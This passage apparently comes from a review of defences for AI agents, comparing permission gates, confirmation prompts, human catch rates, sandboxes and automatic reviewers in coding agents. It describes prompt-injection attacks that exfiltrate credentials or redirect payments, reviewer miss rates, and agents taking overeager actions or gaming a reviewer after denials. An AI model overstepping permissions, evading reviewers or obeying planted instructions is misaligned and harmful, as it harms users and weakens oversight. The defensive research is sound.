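SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of tasks. It lowered the completion rate by about 5, 11 and 7 percentage points with the two GPT models and Claude Sonnet 5, respectively. It raised the rate with Claude Opus 5.5, but that gain has little to do with permissions. The provider's safety filters blocked some tasks that involved login details or phishing messages, and hiding the login details from the main model prevented some of those blocks. A company whose agent doesn't trigger these filters is unlikely to see the same gain.

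MicroNet contains many legitimate transfers, but SOPGuard's scores stayed within three points of the undefended agent's because the researchers approved every request in the ordinary runs. Both defences therefore also reduce usefulness by requiring approvals. SPIDES needed 1.84 per completed task and SOPGuard needed 0.22.

SOPGuard's figure is surprisingly low. If each of the 22 cross-origin tasks had triggered at least one prompt, and the agent had completed them as often as the others, the average would have been at least 0.39. Some transfers probably passed without a prompt. SOPGuard may have assigned the wrong labels, or the information may have been in a form it didn't check. Zverev and colleagues don't report completion separately for same-origin and cross-origin tasks, so the published results don't rule out the possibility that the agent completed cross-origin tasks less often.

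The paper reports separately on the 15 data-dependent tasks, in which the agent's next action depends on something it has read. SPIDES completed between 92% and 99% of these. A related design, which hides untrusted text and never lets the main model read it, completed between 69% and 81% with the four models other than GPT-5.6 Sol. Letting the agent read the text, but requiring approval for what it does next, seems to let it complete many of the tasks it would fail if the text stayed hidden.

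SPIDES also costs more to run. Zverev and colleagues estimate $0.37 to $1.42 per task, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 for the undefended agent. They assume full price for all input, so discounts for repeated text would lower both ranges.

### Comparing the two at equal security

SPIDES stopped every attack, while between 53.2% and 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard. These rates measure what the gate can stop after an attacker has taken over the main model, because the researchers replaced the model's response with the attacker's preferred actions whenever a planted instruction reached it. The rates don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. SOPGuard checks data moving between origins, so many of the attacks were outside its purpose. Of the 56 attacks, 26 stayed within one origin and half aimed at actions rather than leaks.

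SPIDES therefore interrupts the user more often and also protects against more. To compare the two fairly, Zverev and colleagues added approval prompts to SOPGuard until it gave the same protection as SPIDES. Whenever untrusted or private content was in the agent's context, this stronger version asked for approval before any action that could have serious consequences or send data out. They then measured TCR@k, the share of tasks completed with at most k approvals each. With a limit of up to eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than the stronger SOPGuard with every model.

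This is the right comparison for someone who wants protection against every attack in the benchmark. The original figure of 0.22 approvals is more relevant to someone worried only about leaks between sites, who has no reason to accept the extra prompts. The stronger SOPGuard is also crude. Once private or untrusted text is present, it requires approval for almost every action, because it has no detailed labels showing which actions that text influenced. SPIDES has those labels, which accounts for part of its advantage.

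Both sets of results assume an ideal approver. In the six attacks that planted false data rather than instructions, another language model decided which requests to refuse. If the approver wrongly refused 5% of legitimate requests, as in the earlier example, a task that needs two approvals would fail about one time in ten.

SPIDES also depends on accurate labels from website operators. The researchers labelled MicroNet themselves, but real operators would have to label their own pages and keep the labels correct as the pages changed. Zverev and colleagues compare this labelling to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for screen readers.

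On trusted sites, SPIDES fails open because it treats any unlabelled content as trusted and public. If a shop joined the user's trusted list without labelling its reviews, SPIDES would treat an attacker's review as the shop's own words. The agent would trigger fewer prompts and might complete more tasks, so a test of usefulness alone would make the missing labels look like an improvement. On sites outside the trusted list, SPIDES treats all content as untrusted.

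### Whether the origin is the right boundary

Supporters of origin gating point out that browsers can already identify the origin of every page without help from the site. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, part of the HTML standard, describes origins as the "fundamental currency" of web security. Trail of Bits argues that the attacks on browser agents closely resemble older attacks that the same-origin policy helped to contain, and that developers already understand this kind of boundary. A gate also limits the damage from a successful attack, because an agent confined to a mail service and a payment site can't read the user's medical records. Wang and colleagues add that a permission prompt turns an automatic transfer into one the user has authorized, which the same-origin policy has always allowed.

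Zverev and colleagues argue that the boundary is in the wrong place and give two cases from MicroNet. In the first, the user asks the agent to check a discount on a deals website against the normal price on a shopping search engine, so the agent has to carry the product's name from one site to the other. Although nobody would object to the transfer, SOPGuard prompted for approval 33 times, at least once in each of the 25 runs. SPIDES prompted nine times, across four of the runs.

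In the second case, a malicious message on a social network contains an instruction to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. Everything happens within one origin, so SOPGuard never asked for permission, and the address leaked in all 25 runs. SPIDES prevented every leak, but only indirectly. It records permitted readers by origin, so it allowed the agent to type the address into the profile form. It then blocked the click on "Save changes" because untrusted text had influenced the click.

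The two cases show that an origin gate can prompt the user unnecessarily and can also fail to prompt when it should. The researchers chose the cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often either error happens. SPIDES still uses origins for its list of trusted sites and for deciding who may read private data. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend exploring both approaches, isolating agents by origin and also having the browser track where the agents' information came from.

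For now, origin gates have a practical advantage because they work on any website, while detailed labels need each site's operator to cooperate. Where an operator can supply labels, as a company could for its own internal applications, the evidence from MicroNet supports using them.

The table shows what each design would mean for the user in the invoice errand, assuming that the payment site and the tracker are both on the user's trusted list and label their pages correctly.

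| Design | Entering the payee's details | Posting the receipt |
|---|---|---|
| No requests after two origins | Never reaches the payment site | Never reaches the tracker |
| Agent Origin Sets | Allowed if the gate finds the payment site relevant | Allowed if the gate finds the tracker relevant |
| SOPGuard | Prompt, because the details come from the mail service | Prompt, because the text comes from the payment site |
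| SPIDES | Prompt, because someone else wrote the email | No prompt, if the agent kept the email's text hidden |

SPIDES spares the user a permission prompt for the receipt. At the payment form, SPIDES and SOPGuard both prompt the user regardless of whether the invoice is genuine or forged, and SOPGuard's pop-up shows the same site names in either case.

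## Measuring confirmation prompts

Once a policy leaves a payment to the user's approval, only the user's own check can stop a forged invoice. Testers therefore have to measure how much time and effort users spend answering prompts and, separately, how many dangerous requests they refuse.

A confirmation prompt makes the agent wait, takes the user's attention and interrupts the user's other work. Waiting time runs from when the prompt appears to when the user answers, and the agent is often idle during it. Attention time is the part of that period the user spends on the request. If a prompt appears just as the user leaves for lunch, the waiting time may be an hour and the attention time four seconds. Interruption is harder to measure because the loss is in the user's other work. A tester could estimate it by giving people a second task and comparing how much of it they finish with and without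 prompts.

The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that the person refuses. As with a policy's miss rate, a tester should report the catch rate together with the share of legitimate requests that the person refuses.

### Time and timing

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed 80 volunteers as they approved or refused an agent's proposed actions. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt, which briefly described the action, and 33.2 seconds with the most informative design, which volunteers also rated as much more demanding to use.

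Response time alone doesn't show whether a confirmation prompt works. Someone who answers in two seconds may have recognized a routine command or may not have read it. Adding up response times shows how much time prompts take, but measuring their benefit requires a catch rate, the share of harmful actions that users reject.

The timing of confirmation prompts also affects how much they reduce an agent's usefulness. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. People checked the work only at the end in one version, and also at intermediate points in the other. Those points were calculated with a mathematical model to minimize the expected total time. When people found an error, they looked back through the steps and corrected the first wrong one, and the agent redid everything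 after it.

The extra checks cut the average time per task from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5%. They saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. People spent more time on checks in total, but each check was 38% quicker because it covered fewer steps.

A simple example shows the trade-off behind the model. Suppose a task has ten steps of ten seconds each, a check takes ten seconds, and the agent gets each step right 90% of the time. The chance of an error in the first five steps is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Catching it at the halfway point saves redoing the last five steps, so the check saves about 20 seconds on average and costs 10. If the agent gets 99% of steps right, the chance of an early error is only 4.9%, and the same check saves about 2.5 seconds. (This ignores second errors and the time spent finding the mistake.)

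The benefit of extra checks therefore shrinks as agents improve. Zhou and colleagues assumed that agents got 87.5% to 93% of steps right. Every pair of runs they compared contained an error, so the 13.5% saving leaves out the time extra checks waste when nothing goes wrong. Most participants (81%) preferred the extra checks, but they had no other work for the checks to interrupt.

These checks also came after each step was finished, whereas a permission prompt comes before the action. Redoing a step is a reasonable way to fix a wrong item in a shopping cart, but not a payment to a fraudster. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

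### What approval rates can show

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which says this suggests that many people click through without reviewing each command. The figure is compatible with that, but also with careful review. If d is the share of requests that are dangerous, c is the catch rate and f is the share of legitimate requests refused by mistake, then:

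refusal rate = d × c + (1 − d) × f

We can't judge a reviewer by its refusal rate without knowing how many requests deserved a refusal. Suppose 3% of requests are dangerous, and a reviewer refuses exactly those. Now suppose only one request in a thousand is dangerous, and another reviewer refuses 3% of requests at random without reading them. Both reviewers have a refusal rate of 3%, but the second catches only 3% of the dangerous requests.

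For comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that users object when they have a reason to, so a general habit of agreeing with the agent can't explain the 97%.

But people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they intervene while an agent is working, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Users can spot the most common problems in a plan, but rarely in a single command. Plans therefore probably deserve more refusals than commands, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how many dangerous commands users approve.

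### Test prompts

Testers can avoid this problem by inserting requests whose correct answers they already know. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output and treating each one the user misses as direct evidence of weakened judgement. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes the same kind of test for companies' own approval logs.

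A good test of this kind should:

1. choose the position of each test prompt at random, so that some come early in a session and others late;
2. make the test prompts look exactly like real ones;
3. intercept the action, so that nothing happens if the person approves it;
4. include harmless requests that look alarming, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages, to measure mistaken refusals;
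5. keep the test prompts rare, because people who often meet dangerous requests have more reason to look for them.

When test prompts are rare, it is hard to estimate an individual reviewer's miss rate. If a reviewer catches all of 20 test prompts, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. A company can get a useful estimate sooner by pooling its reviewers' results, though a few reviewers who approve everything may go unnoticed in the average.

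### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of this kind on coding agents. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous.

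Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Its figures for how often the two disagreed let us work out the rest:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the reviewer were apparently also harder for people to recognize as dangerous, so the two checks fail together more often than they would if their mistakes were independent.

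The study measured only misses. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary commands or how often the reviewer would have blocked them, so the study can't show which interferes less with legitimate work. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was making the reviewer the default.

A bigger concern is that people may not behave the same way on their own projects. In a test environment, a destructive command can't delete anything the tester cares about. Testers may also have assumed that the vendor had made the exercise safe, or that it was paying them to finish the coding work. All three would lower the catch rate. Knowing about the evaluation could have made some testers more careful, but they didn't know that their answers to prompts mattered.

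Three of the 18 practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they paid less attention to requests in a controlled environment. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 82.2% were more likely to grant a request in such an environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The 13.6% is therefore probably too low for developers working on valuable code, though nobody has measured by how much. It's more accurate for people who regard the agent's workspace as disposable, and they may be right to approve more requests.

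### Whether attention declines

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's stayed flat. This is what research on habituation, the tendency to respond less to something the more often one meets it, would predict. Salerno and colleagues cite research showing that repeated exposure to security warnings can reduce attention. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell, who found that people accept consent dialogs by habit when they resemble familiar boilerplate, and a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, who found that few Android users paid attention to or understood permission screens.

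Agent prompts seem especially likely to cause habituation, because nearly all concern safe actions and they can appear dozens of times a day. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful with requests over time.

Still, habituation may not explain the whole drop from 17% to 5%. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If testers who click quickly get through more prompts, they would be overrepresented in the late group, and its catch rate would be lower even if nobody's attention had declined. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when each tester would see the dangerous command. In a fairer comparison, everyone would answer the same number of prompts, with the dangerous command placed at random.

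If attention does decline, asking less often could be safer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When this reviewer checked all 125 proposed actions, many of them deliberately difficult, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer checked only 64% of the actions, chosen by risk score, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. No human reviewers took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed decline.

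Anthropic's figures allow a similar calculation based on real people. Suppose users catch 5% of the dangerous commands they are shown under a policy that prompts for everything, and 17% under a more selective policy. The selective policy then catches more dangerous commands overall if it prompts for more than about 29% of them (5 ÷ 17). Even if it prompts for all of them, users still approve 83%.

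### What developers say they do

Catching dangerous actions is a different skill from reviewing code, and people who are careful about one may not be careful about the other. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, yet 61% of them often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

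The 61% includes careful developers who often approve internet access without close review but scrutinize every deletion, so it doesn't show that most careful developers approve everything. Among all respondents, the share who often approved a given kind of action without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Learning about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, so something else about these developers probably explains the gap. Still, the result suggests that awareness training alone may not get developers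 to review actions more closely.

Nearly half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Most (76.6%) also said they adjusted their attention to the risk, looking more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read carefully, while 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. These figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different people in different settings, and someone can read a command carefully without realizing what it does. Still, the gap is a good reason not to use a survey answer as a catch rate in a calculation.

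### Giving reviewers more information

Some prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports about agents and files, links 31 of the reports to uninformative approval requests. For instance, approving a command to run a setup script authorizes whatever code is in the script, which the prompt doesn't show.

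Hossain and colleagues studied a case where the problem occurs before the agent asks for permission. A user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoice rows.

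They compared four prompt designs, with 20 people using each. Everyone judged six legitimate and six dangerous requests.

| What the prompt showed | Dangerous requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
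| The same facts, with the combined effect summarized | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Users clearly caught more requests when they had more information. The summary's advantage over the full log is less certain, because the plausible range for the difference includes zero.

Half of the requests in this study were dangerous, far more than in normal use. If only one request in 100 were dangerous and people kept the same error rates and median times, then with the short description they would spend about 27 minutes on 100 requests, have a 45% chance of catching the dangerous one, and wrongly refuse about 8 legitimate requests. With the summary, they would spend 55 minutes, have a 76% chance of catching it, and wrongly refuse 14. The extra time and refusals might be worthwhile for bank transfers, but hardly for every file an agent opens. People would probably also pay less attention than they did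 in the study, because dangerous requests would be so rare.

### Per-action approval, automated review and user-written rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of deciding when an agent should ask for confirmation. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overeager, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

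The first group approved or refused each action. For the second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Total time per person | Overeager actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
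| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 59.6% |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 120 s | 53.9% |
| User-written rules | 10.9 | 129 s | 39.6% |

The user-written rules gave the weakest protection. The difference from approving every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from automated review didn't. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day. They approved 133 of the 199 overeager actions they were asked about. Only 15 other overeager actions ran automatically because of an "allow" rule.

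People who had chosen "never" for an action didn't see prompts for it, which probably raised the approval rate among those who did. But the blocked share in the table counts all seven actions for everyone, so this can't explain the weaker protection. Yan couldn't determine why the group approved more.

In the automated review group, the AI model referred all seven overeager actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds in the group that reviewed every action, but blocked no more of the overeager actions. In this experiment, removing the routine prompts gave people more time for the ones that mattered but didn't improve their decisions.

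Some of these approvals were not really mistakes. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Excluding that action, participants approved 32% of the overeager actions when they saw every request, 40% with automated review, and 61% of those their own rules sent back to them. A stricter test is whether participants contradicted themselves. Before the simulated day began, participants in the third group had said that the agent should never take certain actions. They later approved 24 of the 56 prompts for those actions.

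The rules reduced the number of prompts. Participants spent about 31 of their 129 seconds writing the rules, so someone who kept the same rules would save more time on later days. But the simulation had no real money or messages at stake, so it shares the main weakness of Anthropic's study.

### Replacing the ideal approver

These catch rates help show how much a benchmark result depends on an approver who never makes a mistake. Kolluri and colleagues also tested their agents on WASP, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in posts on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. With OpenAI's o4-mini, attackers diverted the Basic agent from the user's task in 31 of 84 cases. Basic asks for approval before every consequential action, so an ideal approver would have stopped all 31. The table shows what would happen with less reliable approvers, assuming each attack triggers one prompt.

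| Approver | Catch rate | Attacks that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100% | 0% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, summary prompt | 75.8% | 8.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, short description | 45.0% | 20.3% |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | 31.9% |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 35.1% |
| Nobody refuses anything | 0% | 36.9% |

Prudentia, the design that hides untrusted text from the planning model, stopped every attack on WASP without asking for any approval, so its attack success rate is zero in every row. Basic looks equally secure with an ideal approver, but with approvers like Anthropic's testers, attackers would still divert it in almost a third of cases.

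These figures are only illustrations, because the catch rates come from other tasks. An attack that needs several approvals gives the person several chances to notice it. With three independent chances at 13.6% each, 23.8% of attacks would go ahead instead of 31.9%, although someone who approves the first step will probably approve the next. Newer models resist more attacks, which would lower every nonzero figure, but an approver who catches 13.6% of the attacks that reach the prompt still lets through the other 86.4%.

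Mistaken refusals reduce the completion rate too. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action wrongly refused about 6% of the required ones (they allowed 94.1%). If the same rate applied to the AgentDojo results for o3-mini given earlier, and any refusal ended the task, Basic's completion rate would fall from 62.5% to about 59.6%, and Prudentia's from 69.8% to about 68.8%. The estimate for Basic uses the 24.3% of tasks it completed with no approvals, the 30.1% with exactly one, and the other 8.1% with an average of about 2.4, judging by the total approval load. Assuming an ideal approver therefore changes measured usefulness only slightly here, whereas all of Basic's security on WASP depends on that assumption.

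## Replacing prompts with a sandbox or an automatic reviewer

People catch few dangerous requests when an agent asks often, so several companies have redesigned their coding agents to ask less. A sandbox lets the agent work freely inside a boundary and ask only when it needs to go outside it. An automatic reviewer is a second AI model that answers the requests in the user's place. Codex has a mode that uses both, and Claude Code users can combine them.

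### How many prompts a sandbox removes

Claude Code at first let the agent read files freely but required approval for every write, shell command and network request. Anthropic later added a sandbox in which commands can write to the project folder without approval but can't reach the network by default. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) states that this figure comes from use inside the company.

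Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, chose a sandbox over very detailed allowlists for the same reason, as its *Agent Sandboxing* explains. Its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026). Anthropic's figure is 84%, but that doesn't mean its sandbox is better, because the reduction depends on how often the product asked for permission before sandboxing and how much of the work needs the network. A team that edits and tests code on its own machines would avoid far more prompts than a team that deploys to cloud servers all day.

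Both percentages measure interruptions. A sandbox can also reduce interruptions by making a command fail when the agent would previously have asked for permission, so a tester needs the clean completion rate as well.

### What breaks at the boundary

Some tools don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox even after the user has allowed the website or server they need. Anthropic lists plain ssh, which developers use to log in to other computers, and most database drivers, which fail because they don't use the proxy that checks each connection. Tools that manage cloud servers often need to write outside the project folder, which the sandbox also blocks. Zed, a code editor, stops its agent from writing to the folder where Git keeps a project's history, so the agent can't commit its work without an exception.

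These failures can be hard to recognize. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a guide from an open-source project, collects cases in which a sandbox broke legitimate work and the error message suggested the wrong cause. When the sandbox blocked the program that holds a developer's signing key, Git reported that the private key was missing. A blocked test server can produce the message "address already in use". One command for listing virtual machines printed an empty table while a machine was running. An agent that acts on these messages could spend many steps repairing things that aren't broken. The project added a script that detects the misleading errors and prints a hint about the real cause.

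Most of the guide's remedies open one more file, folder or connection, but some can't be that narrow. On Linux, for example, the only setting that lets a sandboxed command reach the signing program also opens every other local socket (a channel between programs) visible inside the sandbox.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code can ask to run it again outside. Depending on the permission mode, a person answers a prompt, the automatic reviewer decides, the request is refused ("dontAsk" mode), or the command runs immediately (bypass mode). The same sandbox restriction can therefore stop a task from being finished under one configuration but only take a few seconds of someone's attention under another. Testers should also confirm that the sandbox was running, because Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing. This part of the system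 therefore fails open unless an administrator changes the setting.

### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

In auto mode, the agent's actions go through these steps:

1. Claude Code immediately runs calls to tools on a fixed safe list, such as reading and searching files. Calls that match the user's own narrow allow rules also run.
2. It lets the agent create and edit files inside the project folder without review, because developers can inspect and undo those edits with version control.
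3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. The reviewer first gives a single-word verdict, under instructions to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to allow, the action runs.
4. If the first verdict is to block, the reviewer considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. The second verdict is final.
5. After a denial, the agent looks for a safer approach. As described earlier, three denials in a row or 20 in total bring in a person or end the run.

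The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It removes the results of tool calls because an attacker's text would arrive there. The company also tried showing the reviewer only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

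Removing tool results can deprive the reviewer of evidence it needs. In the invoice errand, the reviewer would have the user's request and the account number in the payment call, but not the email that supplied the number. It could not distinguish a genuine invoice from a forged one, so it would have to allow both or block both.

### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

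| | Legitimate actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false denials but lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the miss rates in the overeager column are right. In 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would wrongly deny about 850 and miss 0.7 of the ten dangerous ones. With both stages, the reviewer would wrongly deny 40 and miss 1.7, which is about 800 fewer false denials for one additional miss. The first stage would also be unworkable alone, because at a false-denial rate of 8.5%, an agent doing only legitimate work would reach the limit of 20 denials after about 235 reviewed actions.

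The 17% is a rough estimate based on nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set is small because it includes only cases where an agent attempted something dangerous in real work and somebody noticed. Employees had denied some of these actions and others came to light afterwards, so the set may leave out kinds of dangerous action that nobody notices.

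In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR", the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Changing the instructions fixed this, but the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic reports that the share the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic gave no new false denial rate with these results, so the 0.4% rate may not apply to the current version.

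### Why recovery makes a false denial cheap

Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds another route after a false denial, so few sessions fail. The harm from a miss can be permanent, since retrying won't restore a deleted database. This difference would normally favour a stricter reviewer, but Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false denials because it built auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks.

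Trębacz and colleagues report that, inside OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials from its own reviewer. That is lower than Anthropic's "usually" might suggest, but the figure covers all denials, including correct ones that may leave no acceptable way to do the task.

A tester who measures recovery has to check what the agent did next, because an agent that reaches the forbidden result with a different command has also "continued after a denial". OpenAI monitors for attempts to game its reviewer and stops the agent after repeated denials.

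### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that auto-review keeps Codex's sandbox, including its file and network limits, and changes only who reviews the agent's requests to leave it. The reviewer is a separate agent that considers the user's intent, the security policy and the action's likely effect.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied seven. The agent continued in a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask a person after the other three. Interruptions fell from 720 to three, which fits OpenAI's statement that sessions stop about 200 times less often.

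The seven denials are 0.97% of the actions that Auto-review examined and 0.07% of all actions. OpenAI publishes approval rates for both, 99.1% and 99.93%. Anthropic describes its 10,000 cases only as tool calls. If that sample included calls that skip the reviewer, such as file reads, the false denial rate among reviewed actions is higher than 0.4%. These numbers are therefore not a sound basis for ranking the two products.

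OpenAI calculated the 99.1% figure on requests that users had approved. Since people approve nearly everything, Auto-review may have been right to deny some of the other 0.9%.

On artificial test cases, Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections meant to run code or steal data. The 9.7% is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but Anthropic used real incidents, which may be subtler than invented ones.

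Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, tested both products on the same 72 prompt injection scenarios, running each scenario ten times. In Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded in 19.03% of runs with no reviewer and 5.83% with Auto-review. In Claude Code, they succeeded in an average of 0.09% of runs in bypass mode and in none with auto mode. Anthropic's products clearly did better, but mostly because of the models. Codex's sandbox and reviewer together prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while auto mode had very few to prevent. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

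### Running the command before judging it

Both reviewers judge an action before it runs, but the text of a command may not reveal its effect. The command "make clean" runs whatever the project's build file specifies, so it could delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that combines a sandbox with a reviewer. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network, records which files changed and which connections the command attempted, and gives that record to an AI reviewer. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

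They tested it on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool destroys a file, and on 102 safe twins with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The same reviewing model received different information each time:

| What the reviewer received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
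| Also the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Given only the text, this reviewer prevented much of the harm, but it did so by refusing most of the safe work too. Observing the effects removed nearly all the false denials and more than halved the harm. It added about half a second per allowed command to the reviewer's usual three seconds or so.

Wu, Chen and colleagues also ran Claude Code's auto mode on these tasks. It blocked only 3.9% of the safe twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Replacing its reviewer with Caper cut the harm rate to 6.9% and raised the share of dangerous tasks completed safely from 7.8% to 40.2%. The researchers used another company's model as the reviewer in both cases, so they tested auto mode's design, not the product Anthropic sells.

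The tasks also suit Caper unusually well, because all the danger lies in code that the other reviewers don't observe. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 coding tasks, the same replacement reduced harmful outcomes from 14.8% to 10.0% and left safe completion almost unchanged, at 44.0% and 45.5%. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the computer, so a payment, an email or an upload still needs a decision in advance.

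Sandboxes and automatic reviewers also miss different attacks. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code, which then sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that checks actions against the user's request has little reason to block this, because the request came from the user. A sandbox with no access to the destination would have stopped it. In another case, a planted file made the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own servers. The sandbox allowed the upload because the product needs access to those servers to work.

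### What the deployment figures can support

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that among business customers who adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. In the announcement, the company doesn't specify whether it compared these users with their colleagues or with their own earlier work. If it compared them with colleagues, self-selection could explain the whole difference. For example, if developers who already ship ten pull requests a month tend to turn auto mode on and those who ship eight don't, its users would ship 25% more even if auto mode had no effect. Counting pull requests also gives a one-line fix the same weight as a month's project, and it leaves out the time colleagues spend reviewing the extra changes.

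Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. This figure is good evidence that auto mode interrupts people less, as designed, but it doesn't measure how much of the uninterrupted work was useful.

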